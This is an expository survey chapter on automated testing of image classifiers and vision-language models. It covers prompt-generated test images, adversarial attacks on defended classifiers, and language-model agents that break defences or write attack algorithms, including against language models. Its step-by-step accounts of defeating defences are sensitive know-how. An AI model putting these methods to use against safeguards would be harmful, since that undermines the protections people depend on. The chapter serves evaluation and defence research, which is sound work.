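A simulator contains only what someone has built for it. To test a classifier on school buses in snow, the tester needs a 3D model of a bus, a street and a way to render snow, and has to start again for most other objects. A text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description (the prompt), removes most of this work. The tester types "a realistic photograph of a school bus in the snow" and can generate as many different pictures as the test needs.

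With a text-to-image model, a prompt replaces the scene parameters, and the object named in it supplies the correct label. The tester loses a renderer's control over the details, because the model draws a new picture each time, fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, and sometimes omits the named object.

### Turning failures into descriptions

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, combined an existing image generator, Imagen, with an existing captioning model, Flamingo. Their search works like this:

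1. Generate many pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and measure how often the classifier gets them wrong.
2. Group the misclassified pictures by wrong label and by visual similarity.
3. Have the captioning model describe each group in a few short sentences, such as "it is on a yellow flower".
4. Add the description to the prompt, generate new pictures and measure the failure rate again.
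5. If the rate has gone up, shorten the description by trying each sentence alone and then dropping adjectives.

If z is the description and y the correct label, the search is looking for a z with

P( f(x) ≠ y | z, y ) > P( f(x) ≠ y | y ).

Step 4 draws new images and counts both successes and failures, which avoids the mistake Plumb and colleagues warned about in their zebra example.

Wiles and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on three randomly chosen classes and picked one wrong label to look for in each. They counted an error only if the classifier's top three guesses included neither the right label nor a closely related one.

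| Object | Added description | All errors, before and after | Chosen wrong label | That error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | the background is green | 0.11% → 0.64% | snow leopard | 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
| Fly | it is on a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | bee | 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish | it is in a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | chainlink fence | 0.00047% → 1.73% |

The net makes the classifier 3,721 times as likely to mistake a crayfish for a fence. The ratio is so large mainly because this mistake almost never happens without the net. Even with the net, it happens on only 2% of the pictures. Measuring such rare events takes a lot of computation. The first figure for snow leopards required 9.1 million generated pictures.

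The generated pictures were also much easier to classify than real ones. On ImageNet's test photographs, the same classifier mislabeled 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish. The failure rate on generated images is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on photographs.

The generator also makes mistakes. Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 generated images, ten for each of 200 classes, and found that 3.95% did not show what the prompt asked for. In 1.45%, the object wasn't even from the right family. The generator systematically misdrew only one class, porcupines. It must draw flies better than average, since the classifier disagreed with the prompt on fewer than 0.5% of them. But the bee error happened once in about 70,000 pictures, and a generator that drew a bee by mistake that often would explain it completely. Asking for a flower could well make it draw more bees.

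Real photographs are the best check on this. In Google image searches, with 30 photographs per query, the number of flies that the classifier called bees rose from zero to two when the query included a flower. The number of crayfish that it called fences rose from zero to four when the query included a net. Both changes are in the expected direction, but neither would be statistically significant by itself.

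A larger check used 36 other pairs of right and wrong labels, up to 100 photographs per search and five ResNet-50s. The networks made the expected mistake for only six pairs and never made it for the other 30, with or without the added description. The clearest case was robins, which the networks called hummingbirds 1.1% of the time in general and 10.3% of the time when they were flying. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs, but that can't be the whole explanation. The original classifier called 41.67% of generated white, fluffy feather boas Maltese dogs, so if real boas had the same effect, about 40 of 100 photographs should have been misclassified. A description found with a generator is best treated as a hypothesis to test on photographs.

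The search also misses some errors because it starts from what the generator tends to draw. When the researchers themselves asked for Persian cats walking in the snow, the classifier mislabelled them as snow leopards five times as often as with the green background that the program had found, and its total error rate reached 8.15%. The generator also drew a blue crayfish in about 9% of its crayfish pictures, although only about one real crayfish in 10,000 is blue.

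### Covering combinations of attributes

A tester can avoid depending on what the generator tends to produce by listing the attributes in advance. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) does this with PromptAttack. The tester chooses attributes and their possible values, and a template turns each combination into a prompt. The program generates several images per prompt, usually 16, and ranks the prompts by the classifier's median confidence in either the right label or a chosen wrong one. Using the median keeps a few badly drawn images from determining a prompt's rank.

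Metzen and colleagues tested whether naming attributes in the prompt helps an image generator cover all 100 combinations of five car colours, five backgrounds and four body types. With the prompt "An image of a car", at least one combination made up less than 0.01% of 40,000 images. When the prompts named the attributes, every combination made up at least 0.5%, compared with 1% for an even split. CLIP classified 89% of these images as matching the requested combination.

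A hundred combinations are easy to test, but the number multiplies with every new attribute. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, keeps it down by covering every *pair* of values instead of every full combination. The cars have 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of colour and background, 5 × 4 = 20 of colour and type, and 5 × 4 = 20 of background and type. One prompt covers three pairs at once, and 25 prompts are enough for all 65:

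| | Forest | Desert | City | Mountain | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | van | SUV | sedan | cabriolet | any |
| **White** | SUV | sedan | cabriolet | any | van |
| **Red** | sedan | cabriolet | any | van | SUV |
| **Green** | cabriolet | any | van | SUV | sedan |
| **Blue** | any | van | SUV | sedan | cabriolet |

Each cell is one prompt. Every colour appears with every background, and every row and column contains all four types. With more attributes, a much smaller share of the possible prompts is enough to cover every pair of values. Ten attributes with five values each have 9,765,625 combinations, but a few dozen prompts can cover all 1,125 pairs of values from different attributes.

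This test can miss a blind spot that depends on three attributes at once. For example, the table has no blue van in a city, so the test will miss a failure that occurs only on blue vans in cities. Metzen and colleagues therefore covered every triple of values in their main experiments. They described minivans by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations, and tested 1,230 of them.

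One of the worst prompts was for a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. An older network, VGG16, called 25% of these minivans snowplows. Another network, ViT-B/16, made the same mistake on 30% of 1,000 pictures. Changing any one attribute didn't mislead ViT-B/16, so a test that varied one attribute at a time would have missed this blind spot. Metzen and colleagues give the plausible explanation that snowplows are orange and in snowy forests more often than minivans are, and that a rear view hides the plow.

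They also looked for the combination in real photographs. They selected 16 from the web, and VGG16 and ResNet-50 each misclassified eight of them as snowplows, so the blind spot isn't an artefact of the generator. The newer ConvNeXt-B made the same mistake on six, though it had done so on only 1% of the generated images. Sixteen photographs is a small sample, but the generated images clearly made ConvNeXt-B look more reliable than it is.

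A second experiment, which used descriptions of people, revealed a more harmful blind spot than the misclassified minivan. For some prompts about old African men, one network labelled up to 25% of the images as apes.

How well the generator follows the prompt seems to matter more than how good its pictures look. In a trial with known errors planted in a classifier built from CLIP, tests using Stable Diffusion 1.5 recovered the errors much better than tests using two later versions, which followed prompts less faithfully. Pictures made with a shortened generation process looked visibly worse but still worked well.

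### Searching real photographs with a person's help

Photographs remove the question of whether the failure comes from the generator, but someone has to find the right ones and check them. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, built a tool called AdaVision for this. It searches LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images from the web:

1. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign".
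2. CLIP finds images that match it, and the tested model processes them.
3. The user marks a few results as passes, failures or off-topic.
4. The program mixes the description of the topic with up to three of the marked images, preferably failures, and searches for more images like that.
5. When a topic is exhausted, the language model GPT-3 suggests new ones based on the topics that produced the most failures.

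Forty people with some training in the field tried the tool for 15 to 20 minutes, and also a version without the adaptive parts. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve found at least two separate blind spots with it, compared with one using the simpler version. For instance, Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow, and a large classifier tended to predict a microwave wherever there was a kitchen countertop.

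Gao and colleagues then compared the users' topics with groups from Domino, a program that clusters a model's errors on labelled images and writes a caption for each cluster. For every topic they collected up to 50 new images that fitted the description and measured how often the model failed:

| Source of the topic | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain "a photo of" the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
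| Domino, two ways of writing captions | 7.3% and 8.6% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Gao and colleagues summarise the difference as two to three times as many failures, and the table gives ratios between 2.2 and 3.9. Domino's figures exclude captions that made no sense or didn't mention the right object. These were 61.6% of the captions written one way and 33.3% of those written the other way. On the other hand, the new images came from the collection that AdaVision's users had been searching, while Domino learned only from ImageNet's validation photographs. The models make few errors on those photographs, so Domino had few errors to cluster.

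A caption can fit a group of images without explaining why a model fails on them. "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" describes one of Domino's groups well, but the large classifier failed on only 10% of new images that matched it. Johnson and colleagues' participants had the same trouble describing a fixed set of errors. AdaVision's users could test a description on more images and change it when the failures stopped.

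The topics also helped repair the large classifier. After further training on 600 of the images, its accuracy on new images of the same topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, and its accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. Accuracy also rose from 76.7% to 90.6% on photographs from Google's image search, which had played no part in the testing. Training on the same number of ordinary pictures of the objects gave about half the improvement on each collection.

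AdaVision is only partly automatic, since a person decides which topics to explore and which answers are wrong. It also depends on CLIP, whose searches get worse as descriptions get more complicated. The web collection it searches contains few of the images that a hospital or satellite operator would need.

### How many blind spots do automatic methods miss?

Domino's poor showing doesn't reveal how many blind spots it overlooked, because nobody knew how many there were. Plumb and colleagues measured this with SpotCheck, the benchmark of planted blind spots mentioned earlier. Their networks had to say whether a picture of simple shapes contained a square. They were right on about 99% of ordinary pictures and almost never right on pictures inside one to three planted blind spots. Four programs then sorted the pictures into at most ten suspected blind spots each:

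| Program | Planted blind spots found | Suspected blind spots that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% |

These four programs missed between 12% and 57% of the blind spots but raised few false alarms. Many misses happened because a program merged two blind spots into one. All four did worse when a network had more blind spots, and they had trouble with blind spots that depended on the relative position of two objects.

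Blind spots are probably harder to find in real conditions. A real blind spot seldom makes a model fail every time, and photographs vary in many more ways than coloured squares do. Plumb and colleagues could also tune each program's settings on 20 practice cases whose blind spots they knew. PlaneSpot is their own program, which may have helped it. The 12% is therefore better read as a lower limit on what such programs miss. It also covers only blind spots that appear in the available pictures, because the programs cannot find a failure on orange minivans in snowy forests if nobody has photographed one there.

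### Changing one attribute of a medical image

It is hard to change one thing in a picture with a text prompt and leave the rest alone. Hospitals particularly need to make such isolated changes, because a classifier that works on images from one scanner may fail on images from another. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to show what a patient's image would have looked like on a different scanner. It converts the image into hidden numbers, replaces the recorded scanner type, and rebuilds the image from the same numbers. The patient's anatomy should stay the same, so the new image keeps the original label. The generator can change the patient's recorded sex in the same way.

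The researchers trained classifiers on one group, such as chest X-rays from one scanner, and tested them on altered images from that group and on real images from the other group. They then compared the change in performance on the altered images with the change on the real images from the other group. As a baseline, they used simple alterations such as higher contrast, higher brightness or blur.

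| What changed | Comparisons | Correlation with the real change, generator | Correlation, best simple alteration | Generator got the direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, scanner | 18 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Chest X-rays, recorded sex | 18 | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Chest X-rays, both | 36 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammograms, scanner | 27 | 0.69 | weaker | 96% |

This is the best evidence in this section that results on generated images can predict results on real ones, but the correlations somewhat overstate how well the method works. Moving from one chest scanner to the other lowered real performance, and moving in the opposite direction raised it. A test that got only those two directions right would already have a high correlation, even if it couldn't identify which classifier would lose the most. Kendall's τ, which compares rankings and is 1 when they match exactly,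 was only 0.49 for the scanner test, though it was 0.83 when both attributes changed.

On mammograms, the generator underestimated the losses. For the Senograph 2000D scanner, its predictions were off by 0.031 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect classification, while predictions from the simple alterations were off by 0.033 to 0.040. For the Clearview CSm scanner, the generator's error was 0.003, compared with at least 0.013 for the simple alterations.

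A hospital can use such a test when it has images from a new scanner but no diagnoses to go with them. It needs the images because the generator has to learn what that scanner's images look like. The test also assumes that the inherited label is still correct. If the generator smoothed away the signs of pneumonia while changing the scanner, the test would count the classifier as wrong for not finding them. Stammel and colleagues leave an evaluation by radiologists to future work. Someone also has to name the attribute first, so the method can only measure weaknesses that people already suspect.

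### Training a model to ask hard questions

A vision-language model can fail on any question about a picture, so the search space includes questions as well as pictures. Jain and colleagues keep the pictures fixed and search over questions. Their system consists of three vision-language models. The questioner, the only one that learns, looks at a picture and writes questions about it. The target answers them, and the verifier decides whether each question is fair and each answer correct.

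For a question Q, the reward is

R = a · (δ₁ + δ₂) · V · (1 − C) − b · (1 − V),

where V is 1 if the verifier accepts the question and 0 if not, C is 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if not, and a and b are fixed weights. The questioner thus earns a positive reward only for a valid question with a wrong answer, and pays a penalty for an invalid one. To be valid, a question has to be grammatical and self-contained, depend on the picture, and have one clear answer.

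The two δ terms reward variety. δ₁ is one minus the similarity between the question and the closest earlier question that the target got wrong on the same picture. δ₂ is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of recorded questions that begin with the same two words. If a question starts with "How many", nine recorded questions start the same way, and its similarity to the closest earlier failure is 0.7, then δ₁ + δ₂ = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A question with a new opening and a similarity of 0.4 gets 0.6 + 1 = 1.6.

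During training, the questioner writes several sets of questions for a picture, and the algorithm makes the sets with above-average rewards more likely. Jain and colleagues used 1,000 everyday photographs. In the main experiment, the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, was the starting point for the questioner and also served as the target. A model from another company, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the results:

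| Questioner | Valid questions | Valid questions that the target got wrong | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.7% | 32.2% | 109 |
| ConMe, which adapts its prompts to the target's first answers | 76.6% | 39.9% | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 47.6% | 126 |
| Reinforcement learning without δ₁ and δ₂ | 89.7% | 66.7% | 108 |
| Trained on known weaknesses, then reinforcement learning | 86.7% | 50.7% | 109 |

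The version without the diversity terms had by far the highest failure rate, because it repeated a few kinds of question that the target was bad at, such as counting. As with crashes in a driving simulator, the number of failures is a poor goal for a search. With the full reward, the failure rate was 19 points lower, but the questions tested 18 more skills.

Stronger targets failed less often. The failure rate fell to 29.4% against Qwen3-VL-8B, though a larger questioner raised it to 39.0%. Some weaknesses mostly disappeared in the stronger target, which failed on 12.2% of questions about small differences, compared with 58.2% for the small model. Others persisted, and both models got about half or more of the questions about signs and logos wrong.

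These categories look like blind spots, but the failure rates overstate how often the target gets such questions wrong in general. The questioner wrote the logo questions to make the target fail, so a 50% failure rate on them doesn't mean that the model misreads half of all logos. Measuring the general rate would require new logo questions chosen without looking at the target's answers. The largest target had eight billion parameters, and the experiments don't show how well the method would work on today's strongest models.

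For those models, the nearest evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a fixed set of elementary questions. Its 544 prompts cover 20 basic abilities, and it measures whether a model gets a question and slight variations of it right every time. In one example from Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the model is shown a neon sign and asked for the colour of the third letter of each word. Even the best models did clearly worse when they had to be right every time than on a single try.

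Infrequent random errors are enough to produce a drop like this. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets five answers in a row right with probability 0.97⁵, or about 86%. Asking each question only once will therefore miss many of the things that a strong model occasionally gets wrong.

A fixed exam allows models to be compared on the same questions, unlike the questioner, which writes different ones for each target. But a fixed exam goes out of date. Google reports significant progress on the exam within six months and has invited the public to submit, by 15 December 2026, everyday questions that models still get wrong. People find such questions more slowly than the questioner does, but they have a better idea of what counts as an everyday question.

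### Can a model decide which answers are right?

A questioner can produce questions far faster than people can check them, so the method depends on an automatic test oracle. A verifier that is right most of the time may still give badly wrong results. Suppose that the target and the verifier each get 20% of some yes-or-no questions about logos wrong:

| | Unrelated errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
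| Target wrong, verifier right (failure found) | 16% | 0% |
| Target right, verifier wrong (false alarm) | 16% | 0% |
| Both wrong (failure missed) | 4% | 20% |
| **Reported failure rate** | **32%** | **0%** |

The true failure rate is 20% in both columns. The result therefore depends on the verifier's accuracy and on whether it makes the same mistakes as the target.

Related models tend to make the same mistakes. Wiles and colleagues collected 12,332 generated images that one ResNet-50 got wrong, and a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start also misclassified 78% of them. Three networks that had first trained on a larger dataset failed on 39% to 53% of the same images. Across a wider range of networks, errors were most alike within the same family. These were all image classifiers, so the overlap may differ for vision-language models.

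In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, the verifier that gave the rewards was Qwen3-VL-30B, from the same family as the targets. If the verifier shares a blind spot with a target, it accepts the target's wrong answer, the questioner gets no reward, and training steers the questioner towards other questions. Scoring the final questions with Gemini corrects some of the verifier's mistakes, but it can't recover questions that the questioner has been trained not to generate. Training against verifiers from several companies would reduce this problem, except for blind spots that all the verifiers share.

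Jain and colleagues also had people check Gemini's judgments, with five people for each item. The people agreed with Gemini on 80% of 2,000 judgments about whether a question was valid, and on 75% of 1,200 about whether the target had failed. Jain and colleagues call this strong agreement. It looks weaker next to what chance would produce. If about 48% of answers are failures, two judges who guess at that rate agree half the time, so 75% is halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. If 83% of questions are valid, two such judges agree 72% of the time, which is not far below 80%. (The questions that people checked may have had a different mix, which would change these figures.)

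The failure rate of 47.6% could therefore be far from the true value. The comparison between methods is more reliable, since random mistakes by the judge would shrink the differences between them. Mistakes that favour one method would be a bigger problem, and rewarding the questioner for apparent failures could push it towards confusing questions. One published question is which traffic light is immediately left of a train and south-west of a stop sign above it. Valid questions are not supposed to be compositional, but this one clearly is. Jain and colleagues report that their human study confirms the gains.

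People write unclear questions too. While preparing HumanSightBench, Su and colleagues found that many apparent failures of perception came from underspecified questions, which they rewrote until independent annotators agreed on what was being asked. With an automatic questioner, only the verifier checks whether a question is clear.

The oracle is more reliable when it has information that the target doesn't. With a renderer, the number of blocks placed in the scene is known, and a hospital has the diagnosis for the original X-ray. A prompt is weaker evidence, since the generator may not have followed it. Metzen and colleagues also used one model to check others. ConvNeXt-B recognized 99% of the generated minivans that VGG16 often classified as snowplows, which suggests that the pictures did show minivans. Comparing models reveals an error when they disagree, because at least one must be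 wrong, but it can miss errors that all of them make.

People can check a random sample of the remaining cases, as long as it includes answers that the verifier accepted. Checking only the reported failures removes false alarms but can't uncover a blind spot that the verifier shares with the tested model, because the verifier marks the model's wrong answers there as correct.

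## Automating attacks on defended classifiers

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every classifier. This makes scores comparable, but a defence can score well by stopping those four attacks while remaining vulnerable to others. To avoid this, experts design an adaptive attack for each defence, which takes time and skill. Researchers disagree about how much of that work a program can do.

### A defence that hides its gradients

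If the gradient is misleading, projected gradient descent (PGD) can fail to find a misclassified near-copy of the photograph even when one exists. k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), a defence from 2020, is designed to make the gradient misleading. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the largest values, for instance the top tenth, and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer produces the values 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10 and keeps only the largest. The next layer receives (0.50, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the picture raises the second value to 0.51, the next layer receives (0, 0.51, 0) instead, and the network's output can jump. The gradient at the original picture doesn't reflect this jump, because k-WTA sets the second value to zero there, and changes too small to make it the largest have no effect on the output.

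The designers of k-WTA reported a robust accuracy of 13.1% on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked the same networks in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40, but it seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of each picture, which smooths out the jumps. Robust accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Networks of the same design keep more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding k-WTA had made the adversarially trained network much less robust.

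### Thirteen broken defences

Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all of the original papers had tested an adaptive attack, which almost nobody did in 2017. The team still found a stronger attack on every one. Some of the results for CIFAR-10 are:

| Defence | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, new attack |
|---|---|---|
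| k-WTA with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net, which hides random pixels and rebuilds the picture | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Ordinary classifier checked by ten detectors, one per class | 30% | 11% |
| The ten detectors used as the classifier | 55% | 37% |

The defence with detectors shows how small the error in an evaluation can be. Tramèr and colleagues thought its designers had done everything right and expected it to hold. To beat the first version, an attacker has to make the classifier give a wrong label and then get past the detector for that label. The designers' own attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors at once, which wasted much of the permitted pixel change. The new attack targeted one wrong label at a time and kept the best result.

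In another case the error was in the code. The defence rejects an image if PGD needs too many steps to change its label. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the designers' attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss function and over 32% with another, although the two normally give similar results. They read the code and found that the designers' version of PGD didn't take the sign of the gradient, so it barely changed the image whenever the classifier was confident. The defence used the same faulty version to count steps. A fixed set of attacks would have given a success rate against this defence without revealing the error.

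From this work they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated. They give three reasons:

- No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.
- For any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops that attack and is still not robust.
- AutoAttack had only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely, and it can't be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious images.

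The strongest argument is that a defence can be built against any given attack, because this holds for every fixed program, however good. AutoAttack's record only shows the limits of one program in 2020. Tramèr and colleagues also report that all their attacks used well-known techniques. The difficulty lay in choosing and combining them, which weakens their conclusion because a program can search through combinations.

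### A search over attacks

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built such a program. They took published adaptive attacks apart and sorted the pieces into three groups:

- Eight attack algorithms, including PGD, Auto-PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and Square Attack, with settings such as the number of steps and repeats.
- Changes to the network that make it easier to attack. The program can remove a layer, or use a smooth approximation in place of a part that has no useful gradient.
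- Loss functions, aimed at any wrong label or at a chosen one. Some try to make the network's internal values resemble those for a real image of another class.

The program runs each attack on the altered network, but an image counts only if it also fools the original. The search goes as follows:

1. Try each possible change to the network with one standard attack, and keep whatever helps most.
2. Try 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on 100 images. After each trial, a statistical model updates its guess about which combination to try next.
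3. Retest the best 16 combinations on 200 images and the best four of those on 400, and keep the winner.
4. Set aside the images that the winner fooled, and repeat steps 2 and 3 to find an attack that works on the rest. Stop after three attacks.

Steps 2 and 3 require 64 × 100 + 16 × 200 + 4 × 400 = 11,200 attacks on single images, compared with 25,600 for testing all 64 combinations on 400 images. This is adaptive search, as in earlier sections, except that the program searches over attacks instead of images.

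Yao and colleagues tested the program on 24 defences. On ten of them, it produced more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, by 3.0% to 50.8% of the test images. On the other 14, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack's and typically ran twice as fast.

The top of that range depends on extra computation. With the standard settings, nine defences showed a gain of at least three points, and the largest gain was 38.1 points. The 50.8-point gain came from letting the program chain eight attacks instead of three. The tenth defence, k-WTA with adversarial training, was tested at the smaller limit of 4/255. Its robust accuracy was 64.9% under AutoAttack and 63.6% under the standard search, and fell to 17.7% only when each attack could run for up to 30 seconds on an image. That search took 26 hours and the resulting attack took another 38, while AutoAttack took less than three hours. The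 comparison is therefore unequal, although AutoAttack has no setting that would have let it use the extra time in the same way.

The search improved on AutoAttack against defences that hide gradients, add randomness or reject suspicious images. For five adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard, the two programs' figures never differed by more than 0.08 points. AutoAttack therefore seems to be enough for ranking adversarially trained models, but the search is worth running on more unusual defences.

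### Does this refute the claim?

Yao and colleagues compared their program with three attacks that experts had designed by hand and that were missing from its collection of parts. Lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Search | Handmade attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of Stutz and colleagues | 77.6% | 39.5% (26.9% with eight attacks) | 31.6% |
| k-WTA with adversarial training, 8/255 | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0.16% |
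| Detector that counts PGD steps | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0% |

The program can do more than replay the solutions it started with. For k-WTA, the researchers removed from the collection an algorithm they knew would work, and the program found another successful attack. Against the step-counting detector, it chose an old, weak version of PGD, which worked because it didn't make the classifier suspiciously confident. An expert might not have thought to try a weaker attack.

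The test still favours the method, because Yao and colleagues drew their parts from the published literature on breaking defences, including Tramèr's paper, and at least three of Tramèr's thirteen defences are among the 24. A stricter test would take parts only from attacks published before a certain date and try them on defences published afterwards.

The result also doesn't rebut the argument that someone can always build a weak defence that stops a given attack. A program that tries every combination of a fixed set of parts is one large attack, and a designer who knew the parts could look for a defence that stops every combination. Yao and colleagues accept this, call their search space "inherently incomplete" and leave inventing new kinds of attack to experts.

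I think the result refutes the claim in its everyday sense but not in its strict sense. Strictly, automating attacks would mean finding the weakness of any possible defence, which a fixed search can't do. But experts don't reliably do that either. The designers of nearly all thirteen defences had written their own adaptive attacks, all of which fell short. The search already does much of the tedious work of checking a new defence for familiar kinds of weakness.

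One advantage a human expert still has over a fixed search is the ability to read about an unfamiliar defence and write a new attack for it. Agents built on language models can also do this, at least in principle.

### Agents that read the code

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests how well such agents attack image defences. An agent can receive the paper that describes a defence, its code, a limit on pixel changes and 1,000 images. It must return versions of the images altered within that limit. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

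Of the 75 defences, 24 come from a self-study course that presents known defences as short, clear programs for students to attack. The other 51 are real research code from 46 papers. Carlini and colleagues found these by filtering nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years. This left 211 papers with public code for sufficiently different defences, and most of that code would not run even after a few hours of work.

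| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two single models differ by four points on the exercises but by 17 on real code, so an agent's score on the exercises is a poor guide to how well it can attack a real defence.

Logs from the earlier version of the benchmark help to explain the gap. The agent there worked in four stages, and Carlini and colleagues counted how many of the 51 real defences got through each one. The figures are for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which broke 11 of them:

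| Stage | Defences that reached it |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image in a standard format | 31 |
| Obtain gradients | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures happened at the first stage, before the agent had attacked anything. Many defences alter the picture with ordinary program code that is hard to convert into the operations a neural network uses. The agents also failed to break any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. The exercises contain few of these difficulties, which is probably the main reason the agents scored higher on them.

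The later failures are more relevant to the dispute about adaptive attacks. The agent failed on nine defences at the gradient stage, nearly always because some part of the defence had no straightforward gradient. For another nine, it obtained a gradient that was useless for finding adversarial examples. In one case, it had written its own gradient function, which returned the sum of the pixels. When a many-step attack failed because of hidden gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Tramèr and colleagues thought that finding such fixes required a person.

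In the same logs, one agent had more success against k-WTA, reducing its accuracy from 85.0% to 2.0%. The agent may have learned how from Tramèr's paper, which was public long before the model was trained. Carlini and colleagues doubt that such leaks matter much, because giving an agent the published attack did not significantly raise the success rate. Against the step-counting detector, the best agent only reduced accuracy from 49.1% to 36.4%, while the handmade attack reduced it to 0% and Yao's search to 3.1% (possibly on different versions of the network).

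The 37% also understates how well the agents did, because some of the 51 defences can't be broken by the benchmark's definition with any known attack. One of them, a form of adversarial training called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), classifies 85.9% of the original images correctly, so breaking it means reducing its accuracy below 43%. The best agent reduced it to 61.1%, which counts as a failure. But Yao's search got no lower than 60.0% on a version of the same defence, so the agent probably came close to the best known attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the accuracy for every defence as well as the number broken, which avoids this problem.

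These figures are old for this field. The public record of the runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model later than Sonnet 3.7, and the published paper's figures stop at models from the first half of 2025. Coding agents have improved a great deal since, especially at tasks like converting awkward code or coping with an old library. A current agent would probably break well over 37% of the real defences. It's harder to guess how much better it would be at recognising hidden gradients. Rerunning the benchmark would be cheap, since the original agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

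### Inventing attack algorithms

An agent can also develop attack algorithms without targeting a particular defence. *L-AutoDA* (2024) uses language models to write attacks on image classifiers that reveal only their final label. It keeps the better candidates and has the language model produce new ones from them. According to the paper, this takes one to two days, compared with one to two months for an earlier method that assembled programs automatically without a language model.

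In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote algorithms for attacking language models. These algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining known parts, and the agents did much worse without a library of those methods. If agents behave the same way on images, they will be good at what Yao's program does but less good at finding new kinds of weakness. Unlike a fixed search, they could still write a part that the library lacks.

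### Why success is easy to check here

In AutoAdvExBench, a program scores an attack by checking only that no pixel has changed by more than the limit and that the classifier gives the wrong label. As with other norm-bounded attacks, nobody has to look at the images, so an agent can try thousands of ideas and get a reliable score for each.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that automated attacks on image classifiers surpassed anything people could do by hand because a clear goal and a formula for the permitted changes let a program follow the gradient to near the worst case. Attacks on language models have neither. Whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, so researchers often use another model to decide, and that model makes mistakes and can itself be attacked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) observes that people regularly break language models by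 hand, which nobody thought feasible for adversarial examples.

The simple check can prove that an attack worked, but after a failed attack someone still has to judge whether the defence is robust or the attack was poor. Tramèr and colleagues made that judgement for the ten-detector defence, noting that the defence was simple and that doubling the attack's steps and adding restarts lowered its accuracy by only one more percentage point.

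Defences that use randomness also need a rule about repeated attempts. One of the thirteen defences randomly misclassified even unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could beat it by resubmitting an unaltered picture until it was misclassified.

A search over scenes or edited photographs has no formula for checking that an altered image still shows the same object. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) uses two automatic measures of whether its altered images still look right. One compares images using DINOv2, and the other, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of two collections of images. Neither establishes that a particular picture still shows, for example, a school bus. DINOv2 may share blind spots with the model under test, and an average over a collection can hide a few pictures that show nothing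 recognisable.

A small error rate in such a judge becomes a large one once a search starts to favour failures. Suppose that a classifier errs on 1% of clear scenes and on all unclear ones, and that a judge wrongly accepts 10% of the unclear scenes as valid tests. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Random scenes | Scenes from a search that favours low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear scenes | 9,500 | 7,000 |
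| Unclear scenes | 500 | 3,000 |
| Genuine failures | 95 | 70 |
| False failures accepted by the judge | 50 | 300 |
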